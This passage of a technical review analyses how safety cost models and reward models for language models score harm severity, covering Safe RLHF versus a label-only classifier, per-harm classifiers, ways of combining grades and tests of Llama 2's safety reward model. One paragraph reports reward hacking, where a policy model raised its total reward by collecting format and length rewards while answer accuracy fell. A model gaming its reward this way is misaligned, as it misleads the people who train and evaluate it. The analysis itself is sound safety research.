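| How the loss counts labels | Comparisons | Label terms | Best value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per pair, as in the printed loss | 4 | 4 | −0.45 |
| Once per reply | 4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| As in the example from Pandit and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 0.12 |

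In the first case, the equation reduces to σ(−0.9 − b) = σ(b), so b is −0.45 for any number of replies. In the second, it becomes 4σ(−0.9 − b) = σ(b), so b is 0.70. When labels are counted once, even three replies are enough to move the most harmful one across the line between safe and unsafe. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the printed loss, but it does apply to a version that a developer could easily write by mistake, for example by storing the labels in a separate file and reading each one once.

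The example also assumes that the other costs stay fixed. If all the costs could change, training could lower them by the same amount, which would reduce the label loss without changing the ranking. In practice, the penalty on large costs and the network's shared weights limit such shifts, so this is a fair simplification.

Pandit and colleagues make a plainer mistake in a second calculation. They give a safe reply a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.609, and report a loss of 12.2 even though the order is right. But they put the safe reply in the position that Dai and colleagues use for the more harmful one. With the replies in the correct positions, the loss is 0.44.

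The objection still has some merit. A cost of −0.45 corresponds to a 61% predicted chance that the reply is safe, so a small error in the network could raise the cost above zero and misclassify the reply as unsafe. Comparisons between two safe replies also provide little information about harm, and they made up 83% of the third-round pairs. A developer can drop these comparisons and keep the replies' safety labels, so that nothing in the ranking pushes a safe reply's cost up.

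The score can reflect severity only if training keeps the comparisons between two unsafe replies, and for these it matters a great deal how the loss counts labels. If four of five unsafe replies have, by symmetry, the same cost of 0.9, counting each label once gives the mildest reply a cost of −0.70, and the filter would treat it as safe.

### Safe replies with alarming words

Pandit and colleagues also object that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words and ignores what a reply means. They compare its scores with those of their own classifier, called the CS-RLHF cost model, on replies such as these:

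| Prompt | Reply | Safe RLHF score | CS-RLHF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill time at an airport | Suggests reading, music and games | 0.586 | 0.018 |
| How investigators detect poison | Describes laboratory tests | 0.598 | 0.02 |
| How to crush the competition at a bake sale | Suggests better recipes and flyers | 0.724 | 0.419 |
| Where to commit a murder | Refuses and suggests seeking help | 0.985 | 0.076 |

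All four replies are harmless, but their Safe RLHF scores all count as unsafe. The refusal has the worst score, which suggests that the model's scores may depend as much on the prompt as on the reply.

These are selected examples, so the larger tests matter more. On 1,000 test examples from Safe RLHF's own data, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model correctly classified all 534 unsafe replies but only 44 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies of 85.83% for a cost model trained on all three rounds and 95.62% for the first-round model.

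Such a large gap suggests that the two groups used different versions of the model, different input formats or different cut-offs. Ranking pressure can't explain the gap, even with labels counted once. A comparison raises a safe reply's cost only if raters judged another reply to the same prompt to be less harmful. Dai and colleagues collected three to six replies per prompt, so at least one safe reply in six should face no such pressure, yet the cost model recognised only 9% of the safe replies.

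In another test, both cost models scored replies that a Safe RLHF policy model had written to 1,000 prompts, and human experts then judged the same replies:

| Cost model | Replies it called safe | Share of those that experts also called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 91.5% |
| CS-RLHF | 786 | 90.8% |

A misplaced cut-off would explain why the Safe RLHF model passed so few replies, but not why those replies were hardly any safer than the 786 that the new classifier passed. A much stricter filter should let through a smaller share of unsafe replies. The Safe RLHF scores therefore seem to separate safe from unsafe replies less well than the new classifier's on these prompts, wherever the cut-off is. The prompts came from a collection that Pandit and colleagues had put together partly to test this weakness, so they are a hard test for the Safe RLHF model and a familiar one for the new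 classifier.

XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, produced the most striking but least informative result. On replies from the Safe RLHF policy model, the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 out of 1, the CS-RLHF cost model 0.91 and the human judges 0.89. The scoring appears to give a cost model credit each time it rates a reply as safe, including refusals of harmful prompts. If so, a model that rated every reply as safe would score 1. The test confirms that the Safe RLHF cost model, as Pandit and colleagues ran it, blocks far too much, but it can't show that the CS-RLHF model catches harm.

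### Training on labels alone

Pandit and colleagues instead use no comparisons. They start from a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, add a classification output layer, and train only that layer and the last six layers of the original network. The model outputs the probability that a reply is unsafe, and the loss depends only on how well that probability matches the reply's label.

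Pandit and colleagues label a reply unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. Their dataset has about 3,680 prompts with replies, of which they used 2,500 for training. One expert wrote and labelled around 2,280 of them, including many harmless replies with alarming words. The rest came from language models, Safe RLHF's public data and a set of prompts designed to get around safety training.

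The classifier reached 98% accuracy on a held-out set, but that set had only 48 replies. Safe RLHF's data provides a better test. When Pandit and colleagues trained the classifier on the Safe RLHF training examples instead of their own, it classified 970 of the 1,000 test examples correctly. It recognised 444 of the 466 safe replies and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones.

That 97% is far above the 57.8% they measured for the Safe RLHF cost model, but only slightly above the 95.62% Dai and colleagues reported for the first round, which had a similar mix of safe and unsafe replies. The classifier started from a newer language model, so the small difference may be unrelated to the loss. Labels alone seem to be enough to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, and leaving out the comparisons probably gains little. The classifier's better handling of alarming words may also come from the examples the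 expert wrote, which a developer could add to a cost model's training data too.

The two groups disagree about which kind of score works better for training a policy model. Dai and colleagues found that training on a safety classifier's output reduced harm much less than training on their cost model. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced the Safe RLHF cost model with their classifier and kept the training method unchanged. The share of safe replies rose from 57% to 71% on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. But if the cost model in that experiment also treated nearly every safe reply as unsafe, it was a poor signal to train on, and almost any reasonable classifier would have worked better.

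What label-only training gives up is the degree of harm, because the score measures only how sure the classifier is that a reply is unsafe. Three replies that Pandit and colleagues list as unsafe show the result:

| What the reply describes | CS-RLHF score |
|---|---|
| How citizens in a dystopian novel could get information past surveillance, for example with codes and encrypted messages | 0.994 |
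| How someone might disable a tracking device without leaving traces | 0.92 |
| How a character could use social media to find and abduct a child | 0.89 |

The reply about abducting a child is clearly the worst of the three, and it has the lowest score. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way label doesn't capture degrees of harm and suggest severity scales as future work. Comparisons would supply some information about severity, since both replies were unsafe in nearly 44% of the first-round pairs from Dai and colleagues.

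## Adding a classifier for each kind of harm

A safety score alone doesn't show whether a reply violates someone's privacy, as R4 does, or encourages cruelty to an animal, as R5 does. Dimension classifiers identify the kind of harm. Someone running a people-search website might care most about privacy violations, and someone running a veterinary chatbot about animal cruelty.

Developers also need separate scores for each kind of harm to find weaknesses. Hu and colleagues had human raters grade replies separately for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. When a prompt contained harmful sexual content, the reply did too in 24.9% of cases, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the other three categories. One overall severity grade per reply would not have shown which category was worst.

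### Ways to build the classifiers

The cheapest design to run adds the dimension classifiers to the network that produces the safety score. The network reads the prompt and reply once. One output gives the safety score s, and the others give, for each kind of harm k, the probability pₖ that the reply contains it. Training minimises a joint loss:

**Loss = −log σ(s_safer − s_other) − λ Σ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]**

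The left-hand term is the usual ranking loss for a pair. The sum covers every labelled reply and every kind of harm, with yₖ = 1 if the reply contains harm k and 0 if it doesn't. λ sets the weight given to the classifiers.

Suppose R3, the insult, scores 2 higher than R4, and the privacy classifier gives R4 a probability of 0.8 and R3 a probability of 0.1. The ranking loss is 0.127. R4 violates privacy and R3 does not, so R4 adds −log 0.8, or 0.223, and R3 adds −log 0.9, or 0.105. With λ = 1 and no other classifiers, the total loss is 0.455.

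This design needs both pairwise labels and category labels, but they can come from different replies. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a similar network that learns from ratings of several qualities instead of category labels. Its pairs and ratings come from separate datasets. A developer can therefore combine many cheap comparisons with a smaller set of detailed labels.

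With 40,000 pairs, adding the ratings raised a small model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 66.2% to 81.1%. With 400,000 pairs and a different set of ratings, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.8%. In the smaller experiment, the ratings covered helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the gain doesn't show that harm classifiers would help in the same way. The paper also proves that, with enough data, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of output. But the proof assumes that one setting of the network is ideal for both tasks, which rules out any conflict between them.

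*SafeAtlas-VL* avoids such conflicts by freezing the network before training the extra outputs. A new output then can't affect the existing ones, but it can use only information the network already represents. Three of the outputs imitate the verdicts of other safety models, and in the largest version they matched those verdicts 81% to 90% of the time. One frozen network can therefore reproduce several safety policies fairly well.

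The model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can change the policy without adding a new output. It learns to classify and score replies at the same time, from data that show the same reply under both a strict and a lenient policy.

Separate models for each kind of harm are easier to maintain, because a developer can retrain the privacy classifier, for example, without changing the others. But every reply has to be run through every model, and one weak model can make the combined score worse. In one experiment in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, the replies chosen using the combined scores of a ranking model and a separately trained rating model were worse than those chosen using the ranking model alone.

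Another design calculates the overall score from the dimension scores, without a separate ranking output. It needs ratings on each dimension to train the outputs and usually needs pairwise comparisons to learn their weights. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) builds a safety reward from 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse gently or refuse firmly. Many of the features are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the reply is true, for example that the reply criticises the user for asking.

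Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three of these options for models that handle images. GPT-4o rated each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose how much each should count for that prompt. The reward models then had to order pairs by the weighted total:

| Design | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| One output for the weighted total | 79.1% |
| Two rating outputs, then a small network that combines them | 85.5% |
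| All outputs trained together | 96.3% |

The comparison gives joint training an advantage. The one-output model was never given the separate ratings that make up the total. The small combining network received only the two ratings, so it couldn't identify the prompts that called for more weight on safety. A fairer test is accuracy on harmlessness alone, which was 92.6% with joint training and 87.9% with the two-stage design. For pairs with a wide gap, both reached 98.2%.

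### Combining several grades

Suppose four classifiers grade replies for insults, privacy violations, property damage and violence. Reply P has grade 1 on all four. Reply Q has grades of 0, 0, 0 and 3. Which reply is safer depends on how the developer combines the grades:

| Rule | Cost of P | Cost of Q | Safer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.75 | Q |
| Worst dimension | 1 | 3 | P |
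| Average after changing grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 4 and 16 | 1 | 4 | P |
| Soft maximum (k = 1) | 1 | 1.75 | P |
| Veto on any grade of 3 | Allowed | Blocked | P |

Ji and colleagues define grade 3 as widespread and lasting harm, so P should count as safer. Averaging the grades gives the wrong result because three clean grades offset a severe one.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the four weights add up to 1, P's weighted total is always 1, and Q's is three times the weight on violence. Q therefore counts as worse only if that weight is more than a third. But the grade of 3 could instead be on privacy or any other dimension, and the four weights can't all be more than a third, so no fixed weights give the right order in all four cases.

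A weighted sum can work if the developer first converts the grades to a steeper scale. With values of 0, 1, 4 and 16, one severe harm counts as much as 16 minor ones. The developer still has to choose these values, which are in effect a judgement about how much worse severe harm is.

The worst-case rule avoids that judgement. Hu and colleagues apply it by taking the highest of a reply's four grades as its overall severity. But a reply with grade 3 on every dimension then ties with Q. The rule is also sensitive to false alarms. If each of 19 classifiers wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, 32% of harmless replies will get at least one flag. The figure would be lower if the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

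A soft maximum lies between the average and the worst case:

**Overall cost = (1/k) × ln[(e^(k·h₁) + … + e^(k·hₙ)) / n]**

Here h₁ to hₙ are the grades. When k is close to 0, the result is close to the average grade, and as k grows, the result approaches the highest grade. P's cost is 1 for every k. Q's cost passes 1 at k = 0.26 and is 2.72 at k = 5.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply the same formula to rewards, with the signs reversed so that the lowest reward counts most. To test its sensitivity to errors, they replaced the labels for one criterion with random ones. A strict worst-case rule gave the randomly labeled criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while the soft version gave it 1.2 times.

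They also trained models to answer medical questions, using 5 to 17 criteria per question. The largest model's best score on a health benchmark averaged 0.254 with the soft rule, 0.243 with the strict one and 0.207 with a plain average. Replacing the plain average seems to matter more than how soft the rule is, though the criteria measured the quality of medical answers, not kinds of harm.

A veto is the simplest rule to explain to an operator. For example, an operator might block any reply with a privacy grade of 2 or more. A veto can't rank the replies it blocks, so a developer who wants the score to capture degrees of harm among them needs another rule. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to training, with safety as the primary goal and helpfulness as secondary.

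Fixed weighted sums also let a policy model raise the total during training by improving whichever score is easiest to improve. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where the total reward rose while the accuracy of answers fell, because the model was collecting rewards for format and length. With harm scores, a policy model might stop insulting people but keep giving dangerous instructions.

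### Learning the weights

The weights can also vary by prompt. The reward model ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has 19 outputs for different qualities and a gating network that sets their weights for each prompt. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the outputs first learn to predict ratings, and the gating network then learns from pairwise comparisons while the rest of the model stays fixed. ArmoRM scored 92.2% on the safety part of RewardBench.

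Gating on the prompt is risky because a reply can be harmful in ways the prompt gives no hint of. Hu and colleagues found 40 replies that were more harmful than their prompts, and in 32 of these cases the prompt had no harmful content. If a question about dog training leads the gating network to give privacy almost no weight, a reply that reveals someone's address will still get a good score. A minimum weight for each kind of harm would limit this risk.

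Gating may also make a score harder to trace. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a tool for finding where in a network the preference for one reply over another forms. In a reward model with a single output, the preference consistently formed about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average, and the point varied much more from pair to pair.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use fixed weights that need no training. They chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had the language model Llama 3 70B rate the replies in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. For each rule, they measured how often the preferred reply got the higher rating. They also measured the entropy of the ratings, which is low when most replies get the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common.

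Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on data from Bai and colleagues, −0.96 on *PKU-SafeRLHF* and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

**wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)**

Hₖ is the entropy of the ratings on rule k, and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. Suppose 90% of replies get the same rating on one rule and the other 10% get a lower one, while on another rule the ratings are spread evenly over five levels. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, so the weights are 0.66 and 0.34.

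Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about learning weights from pairs. If a rule's ratings are unrelated to which reply is better, the differences between its ratings push its weight up on some pairs and down on others. These changes roughly cancel, so a weight that starts near 0 stays there.

That argument applies to uninformative ratings, which are not the same as high-entropy ratings. If a rule allows only two ratings and always gives the higher one to the safer reply in a pair, it orders every pair correctly, but its entropy is as high as possible because both ratings are equally common. A rule that gives every reply the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight, although it can't separate any two replies.

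This is a serious problem for measuring severity because a good severity scale uses all of its grades, which raises its entropy and lowers its weight. The correlations probably reflect how Llama 3 rated these ten rules, so a developer should check that they hold for severity grades before applying the formula.

ENCORE did well on the safety part of RewardBench:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ranking output | 82.7% |
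| Ten outputs, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten outputs, learned gating | 86.0% |
| Ten outputs, ENCORE weights | 88.5% |

The lead over equal weights is about 22 of the 740 pairs, and 17 of those come from one group of 136 pairs. When Li and colleagues started from another model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. But random weights averaged 80.6%, so equal weights were an unusually weak baseline there. None of these results shows that the weights help separate mild from severe harm, because RewardBench doesn't test that.

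### Checking what an output measures

An output called "privacy" may measure something other than privacy. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model holds information about a given quality by freezing the model and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict labels from the reward model's internal representation of a reply. The paper's benchmark, MRMBench, covers six qualities, of which only harmlessness concerns harm.

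The harmlessness labels are the severity levels from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. In the easy version, the probe separates harmless replies from harmful ones. In the hard version, it has to recognise minor harm as well. Results for four of the reward models vary widely:

| Reward model | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4% | 75.6% |
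| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5% | 48.0% |

UltraRM-13B had one of the lowest harmlessness results in the easy version but the highest helpfulness result, at 74.5%. A reward model can evidently recognise helpful replies well while holding little usable information about harm.

The figures for RM-Mistral-7B look wrong. The hard version splits the harmful replies into two groups, so a probe that gets 79.3% right on it would get at least 79.3% on the easy version if its answers for the two groups were merged. The easy probe probably trained badly, so a low result on this benchmark may reflect the probe as much as the reward model.

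A bigger limitation for severity is that the hard version puts moderate and severe harm in the same class, so R4, the call for harassment, and R6, the deadly attack, would have the same label. Probes also show only that the network contains information, which the final score may not use.

In an informal audit, a researcher tested ArmoRM's 19 named outputs more directly by counting how often each one favoured the reply that people preferred. An output passed if it was right on at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically clear. Only one output passed on 800 pairs from the dataset of Bai and colleagues, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings.

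These totals are weak evidence of whether the outputs are named accurately, because an output can measure a quality perfectly without predicting preferences. The verbosity output scored the preferred reply higher in only 39% of the 800 pairs, but this may mean that people liked shorter replies. The researcher then chose 200 pairs that differed clearly in verbosity and only slightly in other rated qualities, and the output ordered 95% of them correctly by verbosity.

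The audit's results for safety are less reliable. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the output labelled "safety" was right 71% of the time and the helpfulness output 67%. This suggests that the outputs overlap, although the difference is only eight pairs in 200. The audit also lists outputs, such as "engagement" and "depth", that don't appear in ArmoRM's published list, so the "safety" result may belong to a different output.

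Pairs of replies that differ in one quality are still the right way to test each classifier. For a privacy classifier, a developer could write two versions of R3 that differ only in whether they reveal the neighbour's address. If the insult classifier's score also changes between the two versions, the two classifiers are not measuring separate harms.

### How well classifiers identify harm

Ji and colleagues used their labelled data to train a moderation classifier that reports whether a reply is safe, how severe the harm is and which of 19 categories it belongs to. It was right about safe and unsafe 93% of the time. Severity was much harder:

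| Severity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

For each grade, precision is the share of replies assigned that grade that actually have it, and recall is the share of replies with that grade that the classifier finds. The classifier failed to recognise 36% of severe replies as severe.

Ji and colleagues report 85% accuracy on severity, but that figure seems to include safe replies. If the test data have the same mix as the full dataset, the classifier graded about 77% of unsafe replies correctly, based on its recall figures. Grading every unsafe reply as moderate would be correct 72.5% of the time. The classifier is therefore much better at detecting harm than at grading it, and its severity grades would be a poor basis for rules that distinguish grade 2 from grade 3.

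The classifier's exact-match accuracy on harm categories was 71.3%, where one missing or extra category makes the whole answer wrong. Safe replies are easy to match because they have no categories. If the 71.3% includes them, and the classifier recognised about 92% of them, it found exactly the right categories for only about 47% of unsafe replies.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping categories explain some of the errors. Economic crime and white-collar crime often occur together. Privacy violation and cybercrime are more weakly correlated, as are insults and discrimination (0.36 for both pairs). Finer categories give an operator more information but are harder to tell apart, and even the raters disagreed about them.

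Overlap between categories also distorts a sum of grades. A reply that explains how to embezzle money might get a 2 for economic crime and a 2 for white-collar crime, for a total of 4. R5, which urges the user to injure the dog, might get a single 2 for animal abuse. Embezzlement then looks twice as harmful only because two categories cover it. A developer can fix this by grouping related categories, taking the highest grade in each group and adding those grades together.

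Learned weights can compensate for double counting, but then they become hard to interpret. If two categories always receive the same grade, only the sum of their weights affects the score. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 fit the pairs as well as 0.25 and 0.25, so the larger weight is not evidence that its harm matters more.

### When the ranking and a classifier disagree

Suppose R4 gets a high safety score, but the privacy classifier gives it a 95% probability of violating privacy. If the operator's policy forbids privacy violations, the operator should usually rely on the classifier when deciding whether to block R4. R4 may have a high score because it won comparisons with worse replies such as R6, and winning those comparisons doesn't make it acceptable. The ranking is better for choosing the less harmful of two unsafe replies, because a classifier's confidence doesn't measure severity.

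A classifier must be accurate enough to be given a veto. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 233 of GPT-5's 303 flags were false alarms, so a veto based on its grades would mostly block harmless text. A developer should measure the share of false alarms separately for each kind of harm and give a veto only to the classifiers with a low share.

A low safety score when no classifier flags anything may mean that the reply contains a harm the categories don't cover. Ji and colleagues warn that their 19 categories may miss some harms, especially in specialised fields such as medicine and law. Something irrelevant, such as an alarming word in the prompt, may also have lowered the score, so a person has to read the reply to find the cause.

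*SafeAtlas-VL* grades the risk of each request or reply by combining the verdicts of three safety models. The verdicts can combine in 12 ways, which the researchers map onto five levels. The top and bottom levels require all three models to agree, and the middle levels contain the disputed cases. When people compared 1,000 pairs of items from different levels, they judged the higher-level item riskier in 71.0% of pairs, saw no difference in 18.2% and judged the lower-level item riskier in 10.8%.

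These levels therefore partly reflect how people see risk, but they can misrepresent severity. Three models might all flag the insult in R3 but disagree about a subtle plan to defraud pensioners, which would put the insult at a higher level than the fraud. It is safer to send disputed replies to human raters, who can grade the harm and compare each reply with others to the same prompt. Their labels can then correct both the classifier and the ranking.

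## Testing whether the score tracks severity

Suppose a reward model has learned to tell safe replies from unsafe ones and nothing more. It gives R1 and R2, the two harmless replies about the barking dog, the same high score, and it gives R3, R4, R5 and R6 the same low score. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, this model still does well on the 13 pairs whose replies have different severity grades:

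| Grade gap | Pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply | Pairs of two unsafe replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 8 | 5 | 81% |

Accuracy rises with the grade gap, as it would if the model could measure severity, but only because pairs with wider gaps more often include a safe reply. On the five pairs of two unsafe replies, the model does no better than chance.

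### A test procedure

The test needs replies to prompts that did not appear in training. Several raters should grade every reply and compare every pair, and each combination of grades should have about the same number of pairs. Farag and colleagues built their check of household hazards this way, with five pairs for each of six combinations.

Five pairs are too few to test a reward model, because measuring its accuracy to within five percentage points takes up to about 380 pairs for each combination of severity levels. If severity levels are as unevenly distributed as in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a developer would need about 10,000 random pairs of unsafe replies to get 380 that compare a minor harm with a severe one.

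The developer can then measure four things:

1. Pairwise accuracy for each combination of grades.
2. Rank correlation between scores and grades, both within prompts and across them.
3. Recall at the zero point, which is the share of unsafe replies that score as unsafe.
4. How much the score depends on length, keywords and refusals.

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A model that gives the insult −1.0 and the deadly attack −1.1 orders that pair correctly, but a policy model trained on those scores would learn little preference for the insult. Accuracy also counts every wrong ordering equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that, in training generally, some ordering errors damage a policy model and others do not. Its alternative measures, which weight errors by that damage, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did,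 though sometimes still weakly. For a safety score, a simple remedy is to report the average score gap for each combination of grades alongside the accuracy.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match. When both orderings run from safest to most harmful, the model that only separates safe replies from unsafe ones gets 0.85 on the six replies about the dog. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a score measures severity, unless the correlation is also high among the unsafe replies alone.

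Comparing correlations within and across prompts helps find the cause of a problem. If the correlation is high across prompts but low within them, the model is probably scoring the prompt instead of the reply. The opposite pattern suggests that the model orders replies to one prompt well but has no common scale for different prompts.

The scale can be distorted even when the correlation is high in both cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, language models differed in average strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. On average, the models also marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. A safety score narrowed in this way would understate the difference between mild and severe harm. The average score for each grade would show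 both this narrowing and any overall strictness or leniency.

A model can raise its recall by labelling every reply unsafe, and the Safe RLHF cost model came close to doing so in the test by Pandit and colleagues. Recall should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate. It should also be split by severity grade, because missing 10% of attack instructions is much worse than missing 10% of insults. Even perfect recall at every grade shows only that unsafe replies score on the correct side of zero.

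A developer can use edited or specially chosen replies to check whether the score depends on length, keywords or refusals. For length, the developer can compare accuracy on pairs where the more harmful reply is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. The keyword check uses harmless replies that contain alarming words and harmful replies that don't. For refusals, the developer can add an apology to R6 and leave the attack instructions in place, which should barely change the score. These checks are worth the effort because *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, found weaknesses in nearly all of them on two sets of safety questions. However, a model that only separates safe replies from unsafe ones could pass all of these checks.

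### The Llama 2 safety reward model

Meta published unusually detailed results for the safety reward model behind its 2023 chat model, Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues had raters write a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the chat model and choose one according to safety guidelines. Raters also labeled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

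Raters labeled only one reply safe in 18% of the pairs, both safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. The researchers left out any pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer reply.

They trained the safety reward model mostly on safety comparisons, with 10% helpfulness comparisons mixed in. The helpfulness data particularly improved accuracy on pairs of two safe replies, where there is little harm to compare. The researchers then compared a baseline with a model whose loss also included the safe/unsafe labels:

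| | Baseline | With the added safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, only the preferred reply safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Average accuracy | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Recall of unsafe replies | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The baseline was excellent on a fifth of the pairs and not much better than chance on the rest, but its average looks like that of a model that is mediocre at everything. Weighting the three baseline figures by bin size gives 0.18 × 93.0 + 0.47 × 56.0 + 0.35 × 59.5, or about 64%, close to the reported average. If the baseline had ordered pairs of unsafe replies at chance, its average would have dropped by only 3.3 points.

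The added loss raised recall by 17.4 points but accuracy on pairs of unsafe replies by only 0.4. The rise in recall is weak evidence of improvement, because a ranking loss doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale. Subtracting a constant from every baseline score would also have raised recall, and Touvron and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate. The labels may also have helped the model separate safe from unsafe replies to different prompts, as they did in the Safe RLHF ablation, but there is no sign that they improved how well its scores track severity.

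Accuracy also fell steadily as the raters' preferences became weaker. On the same safety comparisons, the reward model that Meta trained for helpfulness did nearly as well:

| Strength of preference | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
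| Average | 64.5% | 62.8% |

The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which makes its result less surprising. Still, a lead of 1.7 points is small for a model built specifically to judge safety.

The average again depends heavily on the mix of pairs. If the four strengths had been equally common, the safety model would have averaged 72.9%, so most of the test pairs must have been close. Close pairs also became more common as the chat model improved and raters had to choose between two good replies. A reward model's average accuracy can therefore fall from one month to the next even if its accuracy at each strength stays the same.

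Touvron and colleagues used the strength labels to add margins to the loss, though they report the effect only for the helpfulness model. The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the closest pairs went from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margins also pushed the scores towards two separate clusters, one high and one low. This is a bad sign for using margins to capture severity, since a graded score needs the range in between.

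By contrast, when three people rated the quality of each answer in a separate test set on a scale of 1 to 7, the average reward rose with the rating. Touvron and colleagues conclude that the reward works as a measure of single replies, even though it was trained on pairs. But a score with only two values could produce the same pattern. If unsafe replies score 0 and safe ones 1, and the share of safe replies rises from 10% at the lowest rating to 90% at the highest, the average score rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

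### A missing sense of severity or disagreement among raters

The low accuracy on pairs of unsafe replies may mean that the model learned little more than how to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. It could also mean that the raters disagreed about these pairs so often that no model could have predicted their choices.

Touvron and colleagues favour disagreement between raters as the explanation for lower accuracy on similar replies. They expected accuracy to fall because the choice becomes subjective, and they report that raters agreed more often on clearly different pairs. *PluriHarms* (2026) gives this explanation some support. When 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, they disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to high harm. Raters might disagree in a similar way about pairs of unsafe replies. However, the study used prompts instead of replies, and people who use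 a scale differently can still agree on which of two items is worse.

How Meta built its bins also supports this explanation. Meta left out pairs in which a rater preferred the unsafe reply, which removed many doubtful labels from the bin where the model scored 93%. The other two bins had no such filter, so cleaner labels may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

Disagreement limits accuracy because a test label from one rater is sometimes the minority view. In the project of Dai and colleagues, whose first round had a similar mix of pairs, raters agreed on about 67% of safety judgements. Suppose Meta's raters had the same overall rate and always agreed when only one reply was safe. They would then have agreed on 59% of the remaining pairs, and that rate is compatible with very different limits:

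| Assumption about the remaining pairs | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| All equally hard, with 71% of raters choosing the more popular reply | 71% |
| Raters unanimous on 18% of pairs and evenly split on the rest | 59% |

Meta's baseline averaged 57.5% agreement with raters on these pairs. If the pairs were all equally hard, the model missed much of what raters could see, but if raters were evenly split on most of them, it did almost as well as any model could. The overall agreement rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

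A developer could collect several votes on each pair to test whether the model's errors come from disagreement among raters or from a failure to learn severity. The developer would select pairs of two unsafe replies on which, say, nine or ten out of ten raters agree, and measure the model's accuracy on those alone. Accuracy near 90% would mean that the model recognises severity when raters agree on it, and that disagreement caused most of the errors. Accuracy near 60% would mean that the model has learned little beyond telling safe replies from unsafe ones.

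Meta could have run a rougher version of this test, because its raters recorded both how strongly they preferred a reply and whether each reply was safe. Touvron and colleagues report accuracy by preference strength and by safety bin, but not by both together. The 94.3% accuracy on "significantly better" pairs might come mainly from pairs in which only one reply was safe, as in the barking dog example. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs in which both replies were unsafe would have been a much better test of whether the score tracks severity.

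Both explanations are probably partly right. The model probably learned more than the boundary, because 59.5% is above chance and luck is unlikely to explain that result over thousands of test comparisons. But the results don't show that it could reliably tell a moderate harm from a severe one.

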